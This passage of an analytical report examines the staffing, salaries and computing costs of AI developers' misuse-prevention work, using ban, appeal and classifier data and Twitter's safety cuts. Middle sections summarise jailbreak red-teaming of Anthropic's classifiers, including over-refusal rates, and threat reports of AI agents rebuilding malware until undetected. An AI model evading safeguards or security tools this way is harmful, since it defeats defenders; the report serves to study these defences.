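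In practice, the advantage depends on clear responsibility, which X and xAI lacked. Moderators who are good at judging public posts may be poor at judging a private conversation that turns dangerous over two weeks, and they must handle the chatbot's cases alongside an enormous number of posts. Independence also suffers, because the owner may want the chatbot to bring people to the social network and keep them there. Staff in Meta's shared functions were senior enough to stop the rules on children but approved them.

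A central team seems best for handling the rarest and most serious harms, provided that some of its staff work with product groups from the start. This judgement rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and a few cases. The companies also differ in size, products and leadership, so a better record at one would not prove that its team structure was the cause.

### Vendor staff and the Sama case

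None of these charts includes everyone who does the work. Developers also use vendor staff, and the best-documented case is from OpenAI's early history.

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya. Many described sexual abuse, violence or hate speech in detail. The workers labelled the passages so that OpenAI could train a system to recognise such text. OpenAI later used that system to keep similar text out of ChatGPT's answers. Time magazine published the main account in January 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with workers. It found that about three dozen people did the work, for take-home pay of between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total, at $12.50 an hour of labour.

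Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project in which it collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Some of the images were illegal in the United States, and OpenAI said it had never intended Sama to collect images of that kind. Several workers described lasting psychological harm, and in July 2023 four of them petitioned Kenya's parliament for an investigation. The OECD's *Kenyan Content Moderators Traumatized While Training OpenAI's ChatGPT*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists trauma, anxiety and depression among the effects. The entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so it adds little independent support for what the workers told reporters.

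The labellers did not investigate users or ban accounts, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. They did the reading on which an automatic safeguard depended. Their number also depends heavily on the method of counting:

- As people, there were about 36.
- As full-time equivalents, there were at most about eight over a year. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours, and one person works roughly 2,000 hours a year.
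- As OpenAI employees, there were none.

The labels remained useful after the contracts ended. The workers who made them had left nine months before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so even a staff count at launch that included vendors would have missed them. A count taken on one day cannot include past labour that a company has built into its classifiers.

Later evidence shows that outsourcing continues, but not on what scale. OpenAI's trust and safety analysts were to set up "vendor programs" ahead of launches. The company's advertisement online in September 2026 lists external vendors among the operations team's partners, and its August advertisement mentions business process outsourcing companies, which supply workers for tasks such as reviewing and customer service. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Cyber Harms*, a role advertised online in August 2026, would manage contractors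 as well as employed analysts. Neither company's advertisements name its vendors or give the number of workers, their location or their pay, so it would be wrong to assume that conditions resemble those at Sama. Contractors who review malware, for example, may be well-paid specialists.

Anthropic's fraud job shows one way to divide work between employees and contractors. The employee decides what counts as fraud, writes a "contractor playbook" and checks the quality of the results, while a "contractor bench" reviews the cases. The job adds one person to Anthropic's staff count, however many contractors are on the bench. If the company later replaced thirty contractors with ten employees, its published team size would grow even though twenty fewer people were reviewing fraud.

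A newer arrangement moves part of the work to customers. Some businesses use Claude on terms that prevent Anthropic from keeping their conversations, which makes it hard to spot misuse spread over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic opened a public test of a system that flags such misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. If a bank's security staff then examine the flagged conversations, they are doing human review of Claude's users but won't be counted among Anthropic's staff or its vendors' staff.

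## What the work costs: salaries, budgets and computing power

A budget would cover contractors and software as well as employees, so it could include costs that a staff count leaves out. But no frontier developer publishes a trust and safety budget. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft file annual reports as listed companies, but they group their spending under broad headings such as research and development or sales and marketing. The cost of misuse work could fall under several of these.

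Anthropic's prospectus doesn't list safety spending separately either. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports operating expenses of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, including $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. An enforcement analyst's pay presumably counts as personnel and the running of a classifier as computing, so readers can't work out the total spent on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, a company may describe its safety effort more modestly to investors than to the press.

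The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis, puts OpenAI's revenue for the year at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, but those totals don't show what it spent on safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides AI companies' spending into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, but it could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic. Anyone who wants a figure for misuse work has to estimate it from salaries.

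### What the specialists earn

Anthropic's enforcement analysts can expect pay in the mid- to upper-$200,000s, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reports that the company's policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives would earn $245,000 to $285,000.

OpenAI offered more for its researcher on biological and chemical risks. The Next Web gives a base salary of up to $445,000, while The Jerusalem Post gives £335,000, or $455,000. The difference may come from converting the dollar salary into pounds and then back at another rate, since £335,000 is almost exactly $445,000 at $1.33 to the pound.

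These are offers, and the people hired may earn more or less. Vendor staff can cost far less. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama in 2021 and 2022, a full-time labeller cost about $25,000 a year, so one Anthropic analyst's salary would have covered about ten labellers.

### An estimate for a team of 100

Suppose Larkfield employs 100 people on misuse in the United States and pays them at Anthropic's advertised rates.

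| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Base salaries | Average of $265,000, the middle of the policy manager's range | $26.5 million |
| Payroll taxes, insurance, offices and equipment | 30% of base salary | $8 million |
| Company shares | Equal to base salary | $26.5 million |
| Total | | $61 million |

The salary comes from job advertisements, but the other two assumptions are guesses. The assumption about shares affects the total most. Without shares, the team would cost about $34.5 million. The mix of jobs has a smaller effect. If 20 of the 100 staff were researchers on $445,000, total base salaries would rise by $3.6 million.

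Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports a headcount of about 5,300, within the earlier estimate of 5,000 to 5,700. Dividing the personnel costs by that headcount gives about $1.2 million per employee per year, most of it from share awards, which totalled $2.2 billion in the half-year. If the personnel line includes all of those awards, the rest is about $360,000 per employee per year, close to the $345,000 that Larkfield pays in salary and overheads.

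At an average of $1.2 million each, 100 people would cost $120 million. That is probably too high for a misuse team, because the average includes AI researchers, some of whom receive extremely high pay. A reasonable range is $35 million to $120 million, with $61 million as a working figure.

Anthropic could easily afford the $61 million yearly cost of Larkfield's team. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so the company took in the team's yearly cost in roughly eight hours. The same amount would have been about 0.2% of OpenAI's 2025 costs.

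The figures were very different a few years ago. The next table uses the revenue history in Rijo's article and Nolan's third-quarter figure, and applies 2026 pay to every year.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Cost of the 100-person team as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 149% |
| 2024 | $386 million | 16% |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 1.3% |
| January to September 2026 | $33.3 billion | 0.14% |

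In 2023, Anthropic could have paid for such a team only with investors' money. By 2026, the cost of salaries was not a good reason for a company of this size to keep its team small, although finding 100 people who understand nerve agents or money laundering may still be hard. Any fixed share of revenue is also an odd spending target when revenue grows this fast. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue would have paid for less than one of Larkfield's employees in 2023 and for more than 700 in the first nine months of 2026.

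### Checks that run on every request

Payroll leaves out much of the spending because software does most of the checking, and that software uses computing power every time someone uses the model. The checks were expensive for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes running the user's prompt, the frames of the finished video and a transcript of its audio through safety models. One of these was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI therefore paid for checks even on harmless requests. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

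OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) explains how the company limits this cost in areas such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out content that touches on the subject, and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then checks that content against OpenAI's written policy. An ordinary classifier learns the policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, so staff have to retrain it when the rules change. With Safety Reasoner, they can edit the policy text instead, but the model has to reason afresh about each item, which takes time and computing power.

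In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the share of total computing power devoted to safety reasoning had "ranged as high as 16%" in some recent launches. OpenAI did not define "total", but it most likely means the computing power used to run the new product, excluding model training. The share may fall after a launch, because OpenAI often starts with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power, which was for alignment research.

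Some costs fall outside both payroll and everyday computing. For example, Anthropic offered prizes of up to $15,000 when it invited 405 outsiders to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with weapons of mass destruction (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model answers ones it would normally refuse. Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer as the model wrote it. In automated tests of an improved version, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests.

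Anthropic's 23.7% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 16%, because it is measured against the cost of running the model without the checks, while OpenAI's is a share of a total that includes them. As a share of the total, Anthropic's figure would be about 19%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an older system of this kind with three newer designs. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of the test questions.

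| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is a share of the computing power the older checks used, not 3.5% extra computing power overall. If the older checks added 23.7%, the final system adds only about 0.8%. This is approximate because Cunningham and colleagues built their older system from different models than the ones behind the 23.7% figure.

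Sending only suspicious cases to the larger classifier, together with newer models and other engineering improvements, cut the cost from 150 to 27.8. The final system cut it to 3.5 by using activations, the internal numbers that the protected model already produces as it writes. It applies a simple formula, known as a linear probe, to these numbers to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. For an open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe sent only 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier.

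If cost rises in line with computing power, then for every $1 billion a developer spends running protected models, the original checks would cost about $237 million and the final ones about $8 million. The first sum is nearly four times the yearly cost of Larkfield's 100 employees, and the second is less than a seventh of it.

A rule based on spending would count this as a cut of more than 96%, yet testing showed no sign that protection weakened. Protection may well have improved, but the evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also changed the test questions and prizes during testing. All of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested protection only against chemical, biological,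 radiological and nuclear weapons. Catching fraud or a slowly developing plan for violence may cost much more.

Better protection can also require more computing power. The single classifier that read the prompt and answer together used 50% more computing power than the older system, but it was harder to fool. An answer about "food flavourings" may look innocent on its own, but reading it with the question can show that it is about chemistry.

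A lower bill can also mean weaker protection. Suppose Larkfield adopts the final system and then raises the probe's threshold, so that 1% of traffic gets a closer look instead of 5.5%. It would save money but miss more attacks, and its accounts wouldn't show whether the savings came from weaker checks or better engineering. The bill can also rise without any gain in safety. Nolan reports that Anthropic relied partly on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. The same checks on the same conversations would cost more at those prices. Spending on safeguards is therefore hard to interpret without test results from the same period.

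### Meta's and TikTok's totals

Social platforms do announce large sums for safety. At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had spent more than $20 billion on safety and security since 2016, including about $5 billion in the previous year. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, said at the hearing that his company expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024.

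Meta's larger figure covers about eight years, while TikTok's covers one. Over a single year, Meta's figure is two and a half times TikTok's, not ten times. The companies also use different labels. "Security" at Meta could include protecting its own systems from hackers, which TikTok may or may not count as trust and safety.

Dividing the yearly sums by the roughly 40,000 safety workers each company claimed gives $125,000 per person at Meta and $50,000 at TikTok. TikTok may rely more on reviewers in low-wage countries, or Meta may count more engineers and servers, but neither company's statement gives enough detail to tell. The companies also didn't say whether the money includes share awards, or part of the salary of an engineer who spends one day a week on spam.

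Another drawback of a running total is that it keeps rising even when yearly spending falls. If Meta had cut its yearly spending from $5 billion to $1 billion after the hearing, it could still have announced a higher total, of more than $21 billion, a year later. These sums also don't show what either company spent on countering misuse of AI models.

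## How much work there is and how many people it takes

A staff count is a better guide to a team's capacity when someone compares it with the workload. For a steady flow of similar cases, a simple formula gives the number of reviewers a company needs:

N = V × t / (H × u)

N is the number of reviewers, V is the number of cases in a period, and t is the average time per case. H is one reviewer's paid hours in that period, and u is the share of those hours spent on review. The rest goes to leave, training, meetings and breaks.

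### Anthropic's bans and appeals

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to read an appeal, look at the account and decide.

- At six minutes each, 398,000 appeals take 39,800 hours.
- A 40-hour week comes to 1,040 paid hours in half a year. If 65% of that time goes on review, each person has 676 hours for it.
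- Dividing 39,800 by 676 gives about 59 people.

If an appeal takes only 30 seconds, about 5 people can do the work. The time per appeal and the 65% are assumptions, not figures from Anthropic. So even an outsider who knows the exact number of appeals can't tell whether a team of 20 has time to spare or a growing backlog.

The average also hides how much the time per case varies. Suppose nine appeals in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes an hour, because someone has to read weeks of chat. The easy appeals would need about 4 people and the hard ones 59. Software that handled every easy appeal would remove 90% of the cases but only 7% of the jobs.

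Spending six minutes on each of the 11.4 million bans would take nearly 1,700 reviewers, about a third of Anthropic's workforce. Software almost certainly makes most of these decisions. Some need little judgement, such as whether an account was opened from an unsupported location, which is one of Anthropic's listed reasons for a ban. One finding can also lead to thousands of bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic bans an account in such a network, a new one replaces it, so the number of bans can rise even if the number of people misusing the model does not.

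Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the appeals, but the error rate among all its bans is probably lower. Only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal, and someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with 20,000 accounts. Dividing the 42,000 overturned bans by all 11.4 million bans gives 0.37%, but that is probably too low, since some wrongly banned users open an account with another company instead of appealing. Anthropic could estimate the true rate by re-examining a random sample of bans. At six minutes each, checking 1,000 bans would take 100 hours, less than a month's work for one reviewer.

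Earlier figures show how fast the work can grow. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The last column of the table applies the six-minute assumption to each period.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Reviewers needed for appeals |
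|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 5 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 5 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 8 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 59 |

If a developer had promised in December 2025 to keep ten people on appeals, which would have looked generous then, those ten would have covered only about a sixth of the work within six months. Some of the growth in bans may come from a wider definition. In August 2025 Anthropic described bans for breaking its usage policy, while its later updates also mention its terms of service and supported-region rules.

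The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled between the last two periods. Anthropic's detection systems may have banned more people by mistake, or its appeals reviewers may have become more thorough or more lenient. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

### Reports of child abuse material

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, up from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash matching. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026), so both companies account for a small part of the total.

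The number of staff needed for these reports depends on how much checking each one gets. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI says that its classifiers flagged images and a person checked them before the company reported them. Checking 126,597 reports in half a year would take about 3 people at one minute per report, or about 31 at ten minutes.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of cases. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or file, which makes the work look larger than it is. But reviewers spend time on flagged images that turn out to be legal, which never appear in the NCMEC figures. A company whose classifier flagged many legal images could need a large child safety team and still send few reports.

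### How the threshold sets the workload

A company can largely choose how many conversations its reviewers see, though not how many users will appeal. A classifier typically gives each conversation a score, and staff set the minimum score for human review.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as OpenAI reported in September 2026. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them each week, reviewers get 1.2 million false alarms. At five minutes each, and with 26 hours of review per person per week, the false alarms alone would occupy about 3,850 people. If the classifier wrongly flags only 0.001%, reviewers get 12,000 false alarms a week, enough to occupy about 38 people.

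The smaller team costs less, but the higher threshold it depends on means the classifier misses more dangerous users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,200 of the chatbot's users are planning violence in a given week, and that raising the threshold cuts the share the classifier catches from 90% to 60%. The number it misses would rise from 120 to 480.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
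| Harmless users flagged per week | 1.2 million | 12,000 |
| Reviewers needed for them | 3,850 | 38 |
| Dangerous users flagged | 1,080 | 720 |
| Dangerous users missed | 120 | 480 |
| Flagged users who are dangerous | 1 in about 1,100 | 1 in about 18 |

Both teams could truthfully tell an auditor that they review every flagged conversation the same day, but the company with 38 reviewers would miss four times as many dangerous users. The auditor could not tell this from its staff count or backlog. The larger team isn't clearly better, because its reviewers would read the private conversations of 1.2 million harmless people every week, and after a thousand false alarms in a row they might well dismiss a real case out of habit. A more accurate classifier would improve on both options.

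A company can also reduce its workload by letting reports from the public wait. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* described a test in which researchers used the account of a 13-year-old to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers. After two weeks OpenAI had replied once, without saying which report it was answering. The test was small, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying. If it did not, it saved staff time by not helping people who had asked for help.

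### What software can take over

Software can reduce both the number of cases that reach a person and the time each one takes. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early plan for this. A policy expert writes a rule and labels a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the expert's answers. Where the labels differ, the expert asks the model for its reasoning, finds the ambiguity in the rule and rewrites it. The expert repeats these steps until satisfied, and GPT-4 can then label content at scale or help train a smaller, cheaper model.

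OpenAI said that this cut the time needed for a policy change from months to hours. It also expected the method to spare moderators much of the distress of reading harmful material. People would still check the results and handle "complex edge cases", so even in this optimistic account, their cases would be harder on average than before.

OpenAI's practice in 2024 was more cautious than the 2023 article might suggest. An automated system recorded each user's violations and sent warnings, but human reviewers typically identified the individual violations that could lead to someone losing their account. People also handled appeals.

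*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest tests of AI moderation. Native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and the team then tested widely used classifiers and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. None could safely act alone, because a setting that caught most of the hate speech also removed a great deal of harmless speech, while a stricter threshold for removal missed much of the hate speech. GPT-5.1 caught a large share only by flagging many innocent tweets.

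The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so a moderator reading at random would find one in about 345, compared with one in about 22 when reading only the top 3.2%. The same moderator could therefore find roughly 15 times as many hateful tweets in a day.

Tonneau and colleagues also simulated how many moderators such a system would need. With the moderator numbers Twitter had reported, it would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. A large reduction required about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because Arabic had a larger volume of tweets and the classifiers ranked them less well. A company with one global staffing figure could therefore protect German speakers well but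 Arabic speakers hardly at all.

These results probably understate what AI can do for a frontier developer in late 2026. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.1, the simulation was deliberately based on slow, thorough review, and hate speech is an unusually vague category on which human labellers agreed only moderately. But better models don't remove that vagueness. When two careful people disagree about whether a post breaks a rule, adding a model's judgment can make decisions more consistent without making them more correct.

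Newer systems perform better on average. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta says its latest AI moderators make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, but that employees complain of wrongful removals and poor handling of nuance. Both accounts could be true, because a system can do well on millions of routine posts and badly on the few that need context.

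A company therefore has to decide which cases the model should pass to a person. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), the company estimates how likely the model is to be wrong in each case, then weighs the harm from a mistake against the price of human review. Suppose a review costs $2. If a wrong decision about a spam account does $10 of damage, the model should decide alone whenever its chance of error is below 20%. If overlooking a planned shooting does $10 million of damage, a person should review the case even when the chance of error is one in a million. The method works only if the error estimates are reliable, but it explains why a company could sensibly automate nearly all decisions about spam and almost none about violence.

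AI also helps with investigations, which take much longer than sorting. Anthropic uses it to summarize conversations, and Google has gone further with SAFE, which Mathur, Zhao and colleagues built to investigate networks of channels that post mass-produced AI videos. One AI agent examines how the channels are connected, another looks for suspicious timing and shared devices, a third studies the videos, and a fourth weighs their findings and gives a verdict. Their paper, *The Synthetic Gap*, reports that early use made investigations faster than workflows that kept a person involved.

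Speed is useful only if the verdicts are right, and faulty tools can mislead an AI investigator. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) describes a test in which AI models relied on four detectors to investigate cyber threats. When the researchers corrupted one detector, the models' accuracy fell sharply. Checking the detectors' output against independent evidence recovered most of the loss, but the result then depended on the quality of that evidence. The test used small models that run on local hardware, and frontier models may be harder to fool. A company that replaces investigators with AI agents still needs someone to notice when a detector fails.

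### What still needs people

New kinds of misuse are hard to automate because nobody has written the rule or labelled the examples yet. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI moderation can only be backward-looking, because models learn from past language while meanings keep changing. That is too strong as a general claim, because a model like OpenAI's Safety Reasoner can apply a newly written rule, but someone first has to notice that the old rule no longer fits.

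In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year and scored each one for risk. Claude graded each user's technical skill, and investigators assessed the actual or potential damage. Skill was a weak guide to danger, and removing Claude's grade from the score hardly changed how the accounts ranked.

The most dangerous user in the study, a group behind a 2025 spying campaign, used 30 known hacking techniques, no more than some low-risk users did. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that carried out whole stages of an attack with little human direction. The standard catalogue of hacking techniques had no entry for this, and a system that sorted accounts by number of techniques could have put the group in the middle of the queue. After the study, Anthropic began building detectors for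 the pattern, so software could then repeat the analysis that people had done first.

Such work involves few cases, but each takes many hours. If an investigator spent 20 hours on each of the 832 accounts, a year's cases would take about 12 full-time people. Reviewing Anthropic's 398,000 appeals at 30 seconds each would take 5. The 20 hours is a guess, and automated tools did part of the work, but a team can easily need more experts even as its caseload falls.

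Attribution, the work of finding out who is behind an account, also depends on facts from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operations that combine several AI models with websites and social media accounts, so OpenAI's investigators get "just a glimpse" of how an attacker works, as one of their leaders, Ben Nimmo, said in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). They may need to ask another company what it saw. AI can speed up the search for matching names or servers, but people usually have to decide how much confidential information to share and whether to accuse a government.

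AI has also made some of investigators' old clues less useful. Anthropic reports that lone operators can now run attacks that once took many skilled people, so an attack's sophistication no longer indicates that a state is behind it. Its September 2026 threat report describes a Russian spying operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Investigators facing such a group have to keep updating their detection rules instead of writing one and moving on to the next case.

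Judgements about imminent violence are the hardest to automate. OpenAI says that automated systems may pick up a warning sign without capturing the user's intent, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. One argument for giving AI a larger role is that a model can read two weeks of chat in seconds and apply the same standard at any hour. But the company has few confirmed cases to test the model on, and often doesn't find out whether a user it took no action against was harmless. It can measure how often the model agrees with its experts, but it can't easily measure how often those experts are right.

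In 2025 a "small team" at OpenAI reviewed threats to others and could ban accounts, according to a company statement that Al-Sibai quotes in Futurism. A small team may be enough if the earlier steps filter well, but it can become a bottleneck if serious cases suddenly increase.

### Surges, nights and single experts

The formula gives the staff needed for an average week, but attacks aren't spread evenly over time. In autumn 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month.

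These figures count attacks on victims, not cases at AI developers, and some of the Japanese breaches didn't involve AI. The British agency also said that attackers were using cheap open models, which a frontier developer can't monitor, and illicitly resold access to other models, which it might be able to monitor. The increase in work at OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore have been much smaller than eightfold, but even a twofold increase can overwhelm a team with little spare capacity.

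Suppose Larkfield's investigators can complete 50 cases a week and usually receive 45. If they receive 100 a week for four weeks, they build up a backlog of 200 cases. When the flow returns to normal, they can clear only five of those a week, so the backlog lasts another 40 weeks. If the team could complete 60 cases a week, the backlog would reach 160 and take about 11 weeks to clear. The extra staff would look idle for most of the year, so a manager cutting costs would probably remove them first.

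Larkfield has quicker ways to cope, each with a drawback. It can raise the threshold for review, but it would then miss more attackers. It can bring in vendor staff, who are useful for spam but would need months to learn malware analysis. It can also block more requests automatically. Anthropic does this for some cyberattacks on its most capable models, and has a verification programme so that people who defend networks can keep working. Automatic blocking handles a surge well because it needs no extra people per request, but someone has to run the verification programme and deal with defenders who are blocked by mistake.

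Teams need to calculate night cover separately from caseload. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about 5 after allowing for leave and sickness. By comparison, OpenAI's 200 or so law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026 would occupy fewer than two people if each took three hours to review, although cases that ended without a referral would add to this. Two people can't cover every night and weekend, and if a user announces an attack for Sunday morning, a review on Monday may come too late.

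Cyberattacks can also succeed before staff return to work the next day. Anthropic's September report describes an intruder who went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If that attack had begun at 7 p.m. and the first analyst had arrived at 9 a.m., the intruder would have had control for 11 hours. Companies can put staff on call instead of on shift, which costs less but works only if an automated alert reaches the right person.

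A developer with a single specialist in nuclear weapons might get one case a month, so by the formula even one person is too many. But that specialist works only 40 of the week's 168 hours, and hiring more fraud analysts would not help with a nuclear weapons case that arrives on a Saturday. A second specialist would cost as much as the first and have almost nothing to do. Sharing an expert with other developers, or paying one at a university to be on call, might be more sensible, and neither would add to the company's staff count.

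## What happened when social platforms cut safety staff

No frontier developer is publicly known to have made deep cuts to its misuse staff, so most of the evidence on such cuts comes from social networks. Twitter's cuts are the best documented, but so much else changed there at the same time that their effects are hard to isolate. The 2020 pandemic is a better test.

### The cuts at Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and later renamed it X. Most of its employees soon resigned or were laid off. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to ask X about its safety staff and published the answers in January 2024. According to the Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X had cut its trust and safety staff by a third, its safety engineers by 80%, the moderators it employed directly by more than half,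 and its public policy staff by almost 80%.

| Group at X, worldwide | Before the purchase | End of May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

These are X's own answers. Australian law penalises companies that don't answer such questions, and the regulator fined X A$610,500 in October 2023 over an earlier set about child abuse material.

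X lost 1,213 safety staff, or 30%, which is slightly less than a third. The losses varied widely by job, which a single figure doesn't show. X kept most of the contractors who read posts, but lost four in five of the engineers who build and repair safety tools. A report that X had halved its moderators would be true only of the 107 on its own payroll. Including contractors, the number of moderators fell 13%, from 2,720 to 2,356.

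X also told the regulator that its responses to users' reports of hateful conduct had slowed by 20% for public posts and 75% for direct messages. Both slowdowns are larger than the 13% fall in moderators. The loss of engineers may be the reason, but there are other possible explanations. Users may have sent more reports, and a team already near its limit can build up a long backlog after losing only a few people.

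### Hate speech and fake accounts on X

The most careful study of what users saw, *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), covers January 2022 to 9 June 2023, which includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. Hickey and colleagues collected English-language posts containing words from a list of hateful terms, from five random five-minute periods each day. They used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, to remove posts that were probably harmless or pornographic. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly harmful, compared with 44 of 100 before filtering.

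The researchers also sampled posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell" to check whether X had become busier overall. The table gives their weekly estimates.

| Weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | About +50% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
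| Posts with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | About +260% |
| Posts with a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | About +30% |

The rise in hateful posts is well supported. It was still 44% when the researchers left out the worst week, in April 2023, when a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman led to a boycott. The increase also remained when they ignored reposts or used a different Perspective score. An earlier study with the same lead author found that hate speech roughly doubled right after the purchase. The newer figure is lower mainly because the researchers dropped one common insult from the list and because hate speech was already high in the last weeks before the sale. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain considered the longer period a strength of the newer study.

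The figures on likes are less reliable. The paper's abstract describes a doubling of likes on hateful posts, but its results show a 70% increase. For ordinary posts, the paper gives the increase in likes as 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly averages imply 32%. The average hateful post received 2.7 likes after the purchase, up from 2.4, so most of the extra likes came from an increase in the number of hateful posts. The researchers used likes because they had no data on post views before the purchase.

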